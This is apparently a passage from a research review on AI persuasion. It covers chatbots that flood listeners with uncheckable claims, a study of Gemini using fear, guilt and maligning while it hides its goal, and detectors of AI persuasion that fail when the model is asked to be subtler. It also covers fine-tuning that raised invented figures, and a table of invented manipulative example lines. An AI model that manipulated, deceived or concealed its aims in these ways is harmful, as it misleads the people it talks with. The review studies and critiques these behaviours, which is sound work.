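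But a fact-checkable claim is only one that somebody could check, and these listeners had little chance to do so. A chatbot that makes 22 claims in nine minutes makes one about every 25 seconds, which is too little time to look one up properly, so listeners have to take most of them on trust. They may also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. A chatbot can exploit that shortcut far more easily than a human speaker, who would need to know the subject well to keep up that pace.

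The chatbots also selected which facts to present. AIhub quotes Rand, a senior author of both studies, as saying that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". The resident who blamed the bus lane for the fall in takings on Mill Road, for example, didn't mention the burst water main. The fall itself would still count as an accurate claim, so a fact-checker would score it highly, and it would add to the chatbot's persuasive effect like any other claim. The number of claims and their accuracy don't show how often the chatbots left out facts like this.

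In the election experiment, researchers randomly assigned each chatbot a candidate to support, and people moved towards that candidate. Some of them would have moved the other way if their chatbot had been assigned the other candidate. They were responding to reasons, but the reasons they heard depended on the random assignment, not on which candidate was better. A fluent list of facts from such a chatbot is therefore weak evidence for either candidate, since the same model could have produced one for the opponent.

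This may be true of every advocate, including a barrister, but a jury hears from barristers on both sides. Argyle writes that letting the better argument win works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. The participants heard about only one position, and some of the information was unreliable. Voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side, which probably makes a single chatbot less persuasive and less misleading than it was in the experiments.

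Researchers could test how much the omissions mattered by letting people talk with a one-sided chatbot and then showing them the best facts on the other side. If most of the shift in opinion disappeared, it had depended on what the chatbot left out. The reversal would show how far the chatbot's selection of facts had moved people from the opinion they would hold if they were better informed. It would not by itself prove that the chatbot had manipulated anyone, because sensible people change their minds when they learn more.

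The finding that people respond to facts is mainly evidence against the charge that the chatbots bypassed people's reason. It is much weaker evidence against the charge that they left people with false beliefs. Nobody told the models to deceive in the main experiments, so the result would not count as manipulation under philosophical accounts that require an attempt to mislead. That defence is harder to use now that the results are public. A campaign that tells a chatbot to fill its conversations with facts, and doesn't check them, can expect a substantial share of them to be wrong. If the campaign goes ahead anyway because the chatbot wins votes, it is reckless in Baron's sense.

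## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

The chatbots in both 2025 studies changed people's opinions, but a skilled person might have changed them just as much. A new team, again led by Kobi Hackenburg, tested AI against the best human persuaders it could hire. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The team registered its designs publicly before collecting data, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

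In the first three experiments, each listener rated one of ten British policy positions, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Every position mentioned a drawback, so listeners saw at least one objection, though nobody argued for it. For example, one position was that the UK should keep the monarchy even if this costs taxpayers money and keeps an unelected head of state. The researchers did not tell listeners whether they were talking with a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. All were instructed to argue with facts because that prompt had worked best in 2025.

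### The human persuaders

The baseline group was 132 ordinary people recruited online, who had no preparation. To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people competed to persuade others. About the top tenth qualified, and 87 of them took part in the main experiment.

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions by voting for those they expected to argue best. They had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. Every group except the ordinary recruits competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and tournament qualifiers also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how persuasive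 they were compared with AI.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Persuasive effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recruits | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament qualifiers | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI beat every group. The canvassers did no better than the talented amateurs, perhaps because they were used to talking with people face to face.

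The researchers found no individual who matched the AI. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, while the AI averaged 13.9 points in the same two experiments. The AI also led on all ten positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially opposed the position.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

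The debaters then wrote longer messages and made about 54% more claims, up from roughly three per conversation to between four and five. Their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance. AI's lead over them was 6.0 points in the first experiment by itself and 4.1 points in the second.

In the second experiment, some listeners also talked with an AI limited to about the debaters' speed and message length. In the first experiment, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. The limited AI waited about a minute and a half before each reply and wrote messages about as long as the debaters'. Models often miss a requested word count, so the researchers adjusted the target every day. For example, if a model had averaged 60 words over the first half of its conversations, its next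 target would be 48, to bring the final average back to 54.

With these limits, AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The AI made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37.

The researchers assigned listeners to the fast or slow AI at random, so this is good evidence that AI's lead depended on how much it could write and how quickly. It also counts against the fear that models have found special wording that gets past people's judgement, because a model with such wording should have kept some of its lead in 50-word messages.

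It is less certain that the additional claims made the difference, because longer messages also leave more room for explanations and replies to objections. The slow AI still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive, so the debaters may have been more persuasive per claim. Still, the listeners' ratings suggest that information mattered. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by almost 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much.

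In the debate experiments, an opponent helped protect listeners by pointing out what the other side had left out. But a person typing 54 words every minute and a half cannot answer most of 37 claims, so in a text conversation the opponent may have to be another AI. Hackenburg and colleagues, like McKenna, worry about the influence this would give the companies that build the best models.

### Errors that listeners did not notice

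Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If listeners had responded only to true claims, we would expect the number of accurate claims to be the better predictor.

This is hard to reconcile with the third British experiment of 2025, in which inaccurate claims added almost nothing to a chatbot's persuasiveness. Neither result is conclusive. The 2026 percentages come from comparing a fairly small number of group averages, so one model that was both persuasive and often inaccurate could account for much of the difference.

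The researchers also asked listeners whether they felt their partner had lied to them. The answers were almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much of what they had heard was inaccurate. The question may have missed some suspicion, since listeners could doubt a claim without concluding that anyone had lied. Still, the result suggests that persuaders lose little trust by being inaccurate. Rogers and colleagues found much the same in their land negotiation, where owners trusted liars about as much as honest buyers until they learned the truth.

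Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A campaign could therefore choose a fairly accurate model, but it would have to check the claims itself, because it could not use listeners' complaints to identify which models make things up.

### Asking for money

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also get people to act. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the same charity. After the conversation, each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

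According to the June 2026 version of the paper, people who talked with the AI gave 17.2 pence more than the control group, and people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. That makes the AI nearly three times as effective, but the ratio is rough because the margin of error for the canvassers ran from zero to 12.8 pence.

The researchers had told the AI to use only one approach, giving concrete facts about what donations achieve, but listeners rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven approaches in the questionnaire. These included stirring emotions, making people expect to regret not giving, and building up from small commitments to larger ones. Some of these are closer to pressure than to giving reasons. The AI may have used them without being told to. Listeners also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so they may have rated it highly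 on everything because they liked it. Deciding between these explanations would require looking for the tactics in the conversations themselves.

### What remained months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the listeners to answer the same questions again. About ten months had typically passed since the first two experiments, and five since the third. AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had faded substantially too. Listeners from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and those who had talked with the AI no longer gave detectably more than the control group. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

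The fading does not show whether the original persuasion was fair. People forget good reasons as well as bad ones, and some listeners had probably heard the other side by then. For a campaign, the fading mostly affects timing, since a conversation a few days before an election could still influence a vote.

Hackenburg and colleagues list several other limits:

- **Text only.** People may be more persuasive when listeners can see and hear them.
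- **Slower typing.** Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of their messages but may have slowed them down, which matters because AI's lead depended on speed.
- **Strangers.** AI may have no advantage over someone the listener already knows and trusts.
- **Low stakes.** Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than choosing a candidate or making a regular donation.

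The listeners were also paid to take part. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, contrasts them with voters in the 2026 US midterm elections. When one campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, only 1.7% of those targeted replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand people targeted. Tadepalli concludes that AI's success in studies does not carry over to the real world. The campaign's figures support only the narrower conclusion that few voters will have a long conversation with a campaign's chatbot. They don't show how far those few changed their minds.

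### Learning more or hearing more than one can check

The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, welcomed the two 2025 studies as good news for human rationality because evidence and argument had persuaded people. He viewed the contest with the experts similarly. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes his argument that if persuasion requires evidence, nobody can persuade people of much more than the facts reasonably support. He adds that people can refuse a 14-minute conversation.

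Some of the results fit this optimistic reading. Listeners felt they had learned more from the fast AI than from the slow one. AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, versus 5.4 among those who knew more), as we would expect if it was giving them new information. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that much human advocacy is selective or misleading, so AI's effect on people's beliefs depends on whether it is more truthful than the persuasion it replaces.

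But the same results are also consistent with the AI giving people more information than they could check, as the 2025 chatbots had done. People who believe an invented statistic will also feel they have learned something, and those who know little about an issue are the least likely to spot an error or omission. Stafford's argument works only if listeners notice when a persuader goes beyond the evidence, and the near-zero correlation suggests they mostly did not. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that people could be overwhelmed by information instead of becoming better informed.

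To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need to measure what people know as well as what they think. They could quiz listeners before and after the conversation on facts supporting each side and on any false claims the persuader made. If the AI had informed people, they would know more true facts afterwards and would not have picked up its errors. If it had overwhelmed them, they might feel better informed without scoring any higher, or score higher only on the facts that helped its side. Such tests are practical. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2026 that talking with an AI raised people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

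Another experiment could hold the number of claims steady, vary how many were false, and give half the listeners time and a search engine to check them. If the less accurate chatbot was just as persuasive as the accurate one, except among people who could check, that would show that the others had been relying on the amount of information and not its quality. In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found a similar pattern with written arguments. When an issue hardly affected people, adding arguments persuaded them even if the arguments were weak, but when it affected them personally, adding weak arguments made the message less persuasive.

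Neither test would show how often the AI misled people by leaving things out. To find that out, someone would have to read the conversations and compare them with the evidence on both sides. Hackenburg and colleagues have published 24 example transcripts and the measurements they took from the rest, such as the number of claims. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the work, does not let them share the other transcripts, because many contain personal data and someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

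## Counting manipulative tactics in a model's text

In a Google DeepMind study published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues examined conversations with the company's Gemini 3 Pro to find out whether it used pressure as well as facts to persuade people. Their results show whether a model that uses more manipulative cues also persuades more people.

### The eight cues

The list comes from El-Sayed and colleagues, who in 2024 described more than thirty features that can make AI persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues consulted experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, and kept the eight tactics the experts thought most important for tracking threats to people's ability to decide for themselves. The examples in the table are invented, and each could come from a chatbot arguing that the police should use live facial recognition.

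| Cue | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a real danger or making one up | "Without these cameras, any child who leaves your sight may never be found." |
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel they have done wrong, or would do wrong by not acting | "If you oppose this, the next victim's family will have you to thank." |
| Othering and maligning | Setting "us" against a bad "them", or blaming someone unfairly | "The people against this care more about criminals than about you." |
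| Doubt in one's environment | Undermining trust in other people, the news or institutions | "You can't believe anything the papers print about the police." |
| Doubt in one's perception | Undermining trust in one's own memory or judgement | "You only think you feel safe in town. You aren't able to judge that." |
| False promise | Offering a reward that will almost certainly not come | "Sign the petition and your street will be free of crime by Christmas." |
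| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to do as others do | "All your neighbours support this. Do you want to be the odd one out?" |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing for a decision by stressing a lack of time or supply | "You have to decide tonight, or the chance is gone for good." |

Several of these cues depend on facts outside the text. A warning about missing children is exaggerated only if the danger is smaller than the chatbot claims, and a deadline is false only if people could just as well decide next week. Noggle's 1996 account has the same difficulty, since it depends on whether a fear fits the facts. Anyone who looks for these cues in a transcript therefore needs to know something about its subject.

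The list also leaves out much of what can be wrong with a one-sided argument. El-Sayed and colleagues had included cherry-picking, which means omitting relevant information or sharing it selectively, and had put deception among the mechanisms with the highest risk of harm, but neither is one of the eight cues. Version B of the speech against Councillor Reed, which blames the bus lane for losses that a burst water main caused, would probably score zero. Version D would score at least two, for the dying mother and for the claim that Reed's supporters despise drivers.

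### What counts as maligning

Othering and maligning is the cue most relevant to arguments against an opponent. It combines two tactics that El-Sayed and colleagues listed separately. Othering divides people into an in-group and an out-group and attributes bad characteristics to the out-group. Scapegoating unfairly blames a person or group for a bad outcome. In the definition Akbulut and colleagues used, blame is unfair if it lacks sufficient justification, which often means the speaker stresses one party's role and plays down other causes.

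Contrasting two groups is not enough to count as maligning one of them. One of the study's own information cards included the argument that a tax break for private schools makes taxpayers subsidise education for the wealthy. This sets taxpayers against wealthy families without describing what wealthy families are like. A chatbot would be maligning those families if it added that the parents look down on everyone else's children.

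Scapegoating is harder to separate from ordinary advocacy. Suppose a text blames landlords for high rents and never mentions that the city has built few homes. It meets the definition's requirement of playing down another cause, but so would most one-sided arguments about rents, on either side. The judge has to decide how much blame the landlords deserve, which the two sides often dispute.

The cue also detects hostility better than distortion. A critic can politely refute a straw man without maligning anyone. A leaflet made of 50 genuine quotations from the angriest supporters of a rent limit might also pass, as long as it included no explicit claim that all supporters are like that. An accusation that a politician took a bribe could be maligning if it is false, or a public service if it is true.

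### Three groups in three countries

The study had 10,101 participants: 3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. The researchers ran a separate experiment in each country for each of three domains. In public policy, participants considered one of three national issues, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between two fictional funds, one steady and one riskier. In health, they chose between two fictional supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that leaves some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

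Within each domain, about a third of participants went into each of three groups.

- **Told to manipulate.** The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular cues.
- **Hidden goal only.** The model had the same kind of goal but no instructions to use the cues.
- **Cards.** Participants did not talk with a model. They turned over six cards that argued for one side.

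Conversations with the model lasted at least five exchanges. An AI judge then checked every reply from the policy experiments for the eight cues. The judge was a language model given written definitions and a few examples. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt. Akbulut and colleagues did not report rates for finance or health because they had tested the judge only on policy conversations.

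These percentages are per reply, so a larger share of people will have seen a cue. If cues were spread randomly across replies, 84% of five-reply conversations with the first model and 37% with the second would contain at least one. The true shares are probably lower, because a chatbot that has frightened someone once may well do so again in the same conversation, which would concentrate the cues in fewer conversations.

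The researchers also ran simulated conversations in which another model played the participant, which let them include a version of Gemini that was only helping someone decide. In that version, Gemini used a manipulative cue in 1.9% of replies. The rate was 22.3% when it had a hidden goal and 64.5% when it was instructed to manipulate. Giving the model a side to argue therefore made the tactics more than ten times as common, even without instructions to use them. The rates with real people were less than half as high, perhaps because real and simulated participants behave differently.

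### More tactics, much the same effect

The next table shows what happened in the policy experiments.

| | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | Not measured |
| Opponents who changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Neutral people and supporters who moved at least halfway to full agreement | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Agreed to sign a petition for the promoted side | 40% | 39% | 34% |
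| Agreed to give part of their bonus to the cause | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Both chatbots beat the cards on the first three outcomes, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two chatbots on any of the four outcomes. One chatbot used a manipulative cue in more than three times as many replies as the other, but the share of opponents who changed sides was only about three percentage points higher.

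That gap has a margin of error of roughly six points, so the additional cues may still have had a modest effect. They may also have displaced evidence, because a chatbot that uses part of its reply to make someone feel guilty has less room for it. Evidence was what persuaded people in the British and American experiments of 2025. If the cues increased persuasion a little and the missing evidence reduced it by a similar amount, the totals would be about equal. The study did not count factual claims, so it cannot rule this out.

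On these figures, a campaign would gain few votes by telling its chatbot to frighten people, but that would not excuse the attempt. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between the harm done by the process of manipulation, which disrespects a person's ability to reason even if it fails, and the harm done by its outcome. They use the cue rate as a proxy for process harm and the change in beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm.

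### Where the instruction did matter

The pattern was less consistent outside politics. In finance, 65% of people whose first choice went against the chatbot's goal switched their main investment after talking with the model told to manipulate, compared with 62% for the model with only a hidden goal and 35% for the cards. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted fund, 49% moved much further towards it with the model told to manipulate, 42% with the hidden-goal model and 17% with the cards. The difference between 49% and 42% is statistically significant.

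In health, the model told to manipulate got 55% of opponents to change their preferred supplement. The other model got 41% to change, no better than the cards at 46%. On their own, the health results would suggest that manipulation works.

But participants also rated the second health chatbot lower on helpfulness (2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5) and knowledge (2.8) than the model told to manipulate (3.2 and 3.3). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health may have made it stick closely to the information in its prompt. A longer instruction with tactics to try may have given it more to say. Without a count of cues in the health conversations, nobody can tell whether the cues or the better-rated conversation changed people's minds.

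Results also differed between countries, most of all between India and the other two. On policy and health questions, Indian participants were less likely to move further in the direction they already leaned, but more likely to take an action such as signing a petition or giving up money. Measuring only opinions would have underestimated the model's influence there.

### Which tactics went with changed minds

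Akbulut and colleagues then checked whether people whose conversations contained a particular cue were more likely to change their beliefs or act on them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Maligning, and sowing doubt about other people and institutions, were associated with more belief change.

A plausible reason for the second finding is that both tactics discredit the sources a person might hear the other side from, much as poisoning the well does.

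The evidence for this is weak, though, because the researchers did not randomly assign cues to conversations, and the model could react to each participant. It may have used fear and guilt when someone was resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the cue and the lack of change. It may have insulted a group mainly when the participant had already complained about that group.

The researchers also tested several cues against four outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, about one test in twenty looks significant by chance. They also revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. A much better test would be an experiment that told one chatbot to malign opponents and told an otherwise identical one not to.

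### One-sided cards and hidden goals

The cards and the hidden goals both limit what the study can show about manipulation. The cards were one-sided but looked more neutral than they were. The researchers presented them as opinions summarised from the top Google search results in the policy experiments, and as reviews from a focus group in health. Participants could easily have taken them for a fair sample.

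Some cards also used strong language. One contained the claim that making India's gig workers full employees could destroy the livelihoods of millions of low-skilled young people. Whether that is an appeal to fear depends on how likely that outcome is. The judge checked only the model's replies, so nobody knows how the cards would have scored.

The chatbots in both AI groups also hid their goal. If manipulation means hidden influence, both were manipulative from the first message, even in the 91% of the second model's replies that contained no cue. The prompt told that model not to deceive anyone, but hiding the goal could itself mislead people about why it was talking to them.

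Participants' ratings suggest that many did not notice the chatbot's hidden goal, whereas a barrister's audience knows that the barrister is arguing for one side. In the policy experiments, participants rated the statement that the chatbot gave them a balanced and objective perspective. The score was 3.7 out of 5 for the model with only a hidden goal and 3.5 for the model told to manipulate. They gave nearly the same scores to the statement that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves.

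No group talked with a chatbot that openly declared its side, so it is unclear how much of the effect depended on concealment. If an open chatbot had changed just as many minds, the hidden goal could not explain why people were persuaded, though it would still be objectionable on some accounts.

### Whether an AI judge can recognise the cues

The cue rates depend on the accuracy of the judge that produced them. Akbulut and colleagues first tested the judge on clear examples that two to five professors had labelled for each cue, and it was right 94.8% of the time.

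They then made a harder test from up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Two people labelled each reply, and the judge agreed with the human labels only 57.3% of the time. When the judge marked a cue as present, the people agreed in about 70% of cases. The clear examples show that the judge can recognise a crude threat or insult, but the harder ones are closer to what a skilled persuader would write.

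Human labels were not a reliable standard either. When experts labelled a few of the difficult replies, their agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with the ordinary human raters was −0.046, slightly worse than chance. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge applies a more stable definition of the cues than laypeople do. Agreement this low also suggests that the borderline cases may have no settled answer.

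The judge can still be useful for comparisons. It applied the same standard to both chatbots, and the gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is too large for a few disputed replies to explain. It also flagged very little in the simulated conversations where Gemini was only helping, so it does not flag replies indiscriminately. The exact figure of 8.8% is less reliable, because many cues from a model that was not instructed to use them are probably borderline.

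Even a perfect judge would have to give a single label to a reply that mixes rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who explains the proven benefits of exercise but also shames a client about his body. A reply that did both would count as containing a manipulative cue, however good its evidence.

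### When a writer tries to avoid detection

Someone who knows that a judge is looking for crude tactics can ask a model for subtler ones. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, tested how well this works. They took human-written persuasive texts from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds. Four language models then produced new versions in four ways: paraphrasing the text, making its persuasion subtler, making it more intense, and writing a new text from a one-sentence summary. The resulting collection, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 texts in six languages.

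The researchers asked four models to sort persuasive texts from non-persuasive ones. Each model's score combined the share of persuasive texts it found with the share of texts it flagged that were in fact persuasive. In English, scores were 9.75% higher for texts written freely from a summary than for the human originals, and 5.33% higher for the intensified versions. Paraphrasing made almost no difference. For the subtle versions, scores fell by 20.42% on average, and the other five languages showed the same pattern.

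AI persuasion is easy to detect when nobody has tried to disguise it, because models told to persuade tend to overdo it. Adding one sentence to the prompt that asks for less detectable persuasion makes it much harder to detect. A developer who tests a model only with plain instructions may overestimate how well its monitoring would work against a careful user.

Human annotators checked 400 of the English texts from all four methods, and about 98% met the criteria for being persuasive and following the instructions. This partly answers the objection that the detectors were right not to flag some of the subtle texts because those texts were less persuasive. But the annotators judged the writing, which does not show whether readers would have changed their minds.

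The benchmark's detectors are meant to flag any attempt to persuade, fair or unfair, so they could flag both a sober letter to a newspaper and a smear. To detect manipulation, they would have to distinguish unfair persuasion from fair persuasion, which is harder.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, show that finding persuasion in a text means little. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from questions people had asked on Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and how things work. In one set of conversations, where the models had no instruction to persuade, an AI annotator looked for 40 persuasive techniques and found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 replies.

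The most common technique was the logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of the replies, followed by framing at 34.3%. In conversations about mental health, the most distinctive technique was encouragement. Under this list, a chatbot is using persuasion when it explains why a student should see a counsellor or tells her she can get through the year, though most people would call both good advice.

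For comparison, the researchers analysed 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. Only 63.4% contained a technique, and 22.6% used a logical appeal. People relied more than the models on negative emotions and personal stories, and only people made threats. Models tend to write long, structured answers, which may partly explain why more of their replies contained a technique, since a longer text has more room for one.

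These models used persuasion in almost every reply, while Gemini used a manipulative cue in only 1.9% of replies when it was helping a simulated user decide. The two studies used different models and topics, so the figures are not directly comparable, but most of the difference probably comes from which tactics are on each list. Nearly every useful answer gives a reason, which is enough to count as persuasion on the first list, but almost none contain any of the eight forms of pressure on the second. A slanted summary of rent control could also contain none of the eight.

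The categories also leave room for disagreement. Before the researchers used the AI annotator, two experts independently labelled 53 replies. Their agreement was 0.85 with all the labels pooled, but only 0.60 with each technique weighted equally, so some techniques were much harder to agree on.

### Why tests of the same model disagree

In October 2026, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen models (*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*). All nine were automatic, and in most of them a second AI played the person to be persuaded. In one test, the model tried to change the listener's opinion on a social issue. In others, it had to make the listener believe a false claim, act as a con artist asking for money, or get the listener to say a secret word without noticing.

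Seven models each came first on at least one test. The researchers measured how closely the tests' rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Agreement among the eight most reliable tests averaged 0.25. Each of these tests gave fairly stable results when the researchers checked it against itself, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. For the five strongest models alone, the tests' average agreement was 0.

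Refusals are part of the explanation. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, was among the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It had refused every game with the secret word and nearly every request to act as a con artist, and each refusal scored zero, the same as a failed attempt. When the researchers left refusals out, average agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

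A model can refuse to argue for a false claim without saying so. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead. When it did argue as asked, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across all the models. Its ordinary score on this test therefore reflects its willingness to mislead more than its ability to do so, and a user who got around its safeguards would have access to that ability.

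The tests also differ in what they measure. One gives the model a list of fifteen manipulative strategies for talking a reluctant listener into a harmless request. Dementaviciute and colleagues classified it as a test of rational persuasion. That may be sensible if manipulation is defined by outcomes, since the request does no harm, but a model that used those strategies would be manipulating the listener under any definition based on methods.

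Even tests of manipulation can give conflicting results. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite another 2026 comparison, by Zaman and colleagues, which ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings. The average agreement between the rankings was about 0.06, so a model that often manipulated in one setting was hardly more likely than the others to do so in another. Gemini's results for politics and health are consistent with this.

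Unlike the DeepMind study, both comparisons rely on simulated listeners, which may fall for things that a person would not. The nine tests used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, wherever they needed one. But experiments with people are slower and more expensive, and researchers cannot ethically let a chatbot talk participants out of their savings. For the most harmful kinds of manipulation, simulated victims may be the only ones available before a model's release.

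Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend that developers use several tasks suited to the risk, state what they asked the model to do, and report refusals separately from success. A regulator could then distinguish a model that cannot manipulate from one that can but refused to.

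## Training models to win votes

A campaign can download a freely available model and train it further on whatever text wins the most votes, so tests done before the model's release may not show how it will behave afterward. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tried this kind of training with simulated voters. The trained models won more votes, but they also used more populist language and more numbers that were not in the material they were given.

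Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible who supposedly demanded child sacrifice. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the title to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the name for races to the bottom, in which competitors give up things they value to avoid losing.

### How the election worked

El and Zou used biographies of real candidates for the US Congress, 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing.

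1. The model reads a biography and writes two versions of a one-paragraph campaign statement. Its instructions are to be as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays 20 voters. Each voter reads the two statements as if they came from rival candidates, comments on them and picks one.
3. The researchers keep the statement that most voters chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discard the other.
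4. They fine-tune the model on the winners, which makes it more likely to write similar text in future.

This method is called rejection fine-tuning. A second method, text feedback, adds the task of predicting what the voters wrote about both statements. These comments may show which phrase attracted a voter or put her off, while her vote shows only which statement won.

The researchers trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A training run took one to two hours on a single chip. OpenAI refused to let them fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on election material, but a campaign does not need a company's permission to fine-tune a model it has downloaded.

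For the test, the trained and untrained versions each wrote a statement for every new candidate, and the simulated voters chose between the two statements. The larger GPT-4o then labeled a statement as disinformation if it introduced any number not in the prompt, and as populist if it used charged language such as "take back" or "the system is broken".

### Small changes in the text

| Model and method | Win rate against the untrained version | Disinformation | Populist language |
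|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% (+22.3%) | 26.69% → 30.01% (+12.5%) |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% (+26.8%) | 26.69% → 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) | 23.02% → 24.45% (+6.2%) |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8.5%) |

The percentages in brackets are relative increases. In the first row, a 22.3% rise in disinformation means that about 71 of 1,024 statements contained a new number, up from 58. Populist language appeared in about 34 more statements, but 273 had contained it before any training.

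Thirteen extra statements out of 1,024 could easily be due to chance, and the same model's increase in populism is borderline. GPT-4o's verdicts also varied, with the disinformation rate for untrained Qwen ranging from 5.27% to 6.25% over three checks of the statements. The better evidence is that disinformation and populism both rose for both models under both methods.

El and Zou's abstract combines results from different models when it reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The first figure matches Llama with text feedback, while the other two match Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The figures for Llama with text feedback are 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric, so the abstract understates the first increase and overstates the second. Its sales figures also mix the two training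 methods. The abstract is unchanged in the 2026 programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

The most striking number in the abstract, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from a separate task in which the models wrote social media posts about news articles to win likes. It describes Qwen, whose disinformation rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79% with text feedback. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with the same method and to 6.64% with rejection fine-tuning, although its posts became more popular both times. So a model can win more approval while inventing fewer numbers. Even after the increase, Qwen's rate was lower than Llama's.

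### From a boast to an accusation

El and Zou give an example of how the language changed. The untrained model generated a vague boast that a candidate was a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After rejection fine-tuning, it generated an accusation against opponents, with the candidate running to stand against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

The accusation contains no number, so it would pass the disinformation check. It would probably count as maligning under the DeepMind study's definitions. On Noggle's 1996 account, it is manipulative if the speaker is trying to cause more alarm than the facts justify. The phrase may have come from the candidate's biography, which the paper does not include. If so, the model followed its instruction to be faithful.

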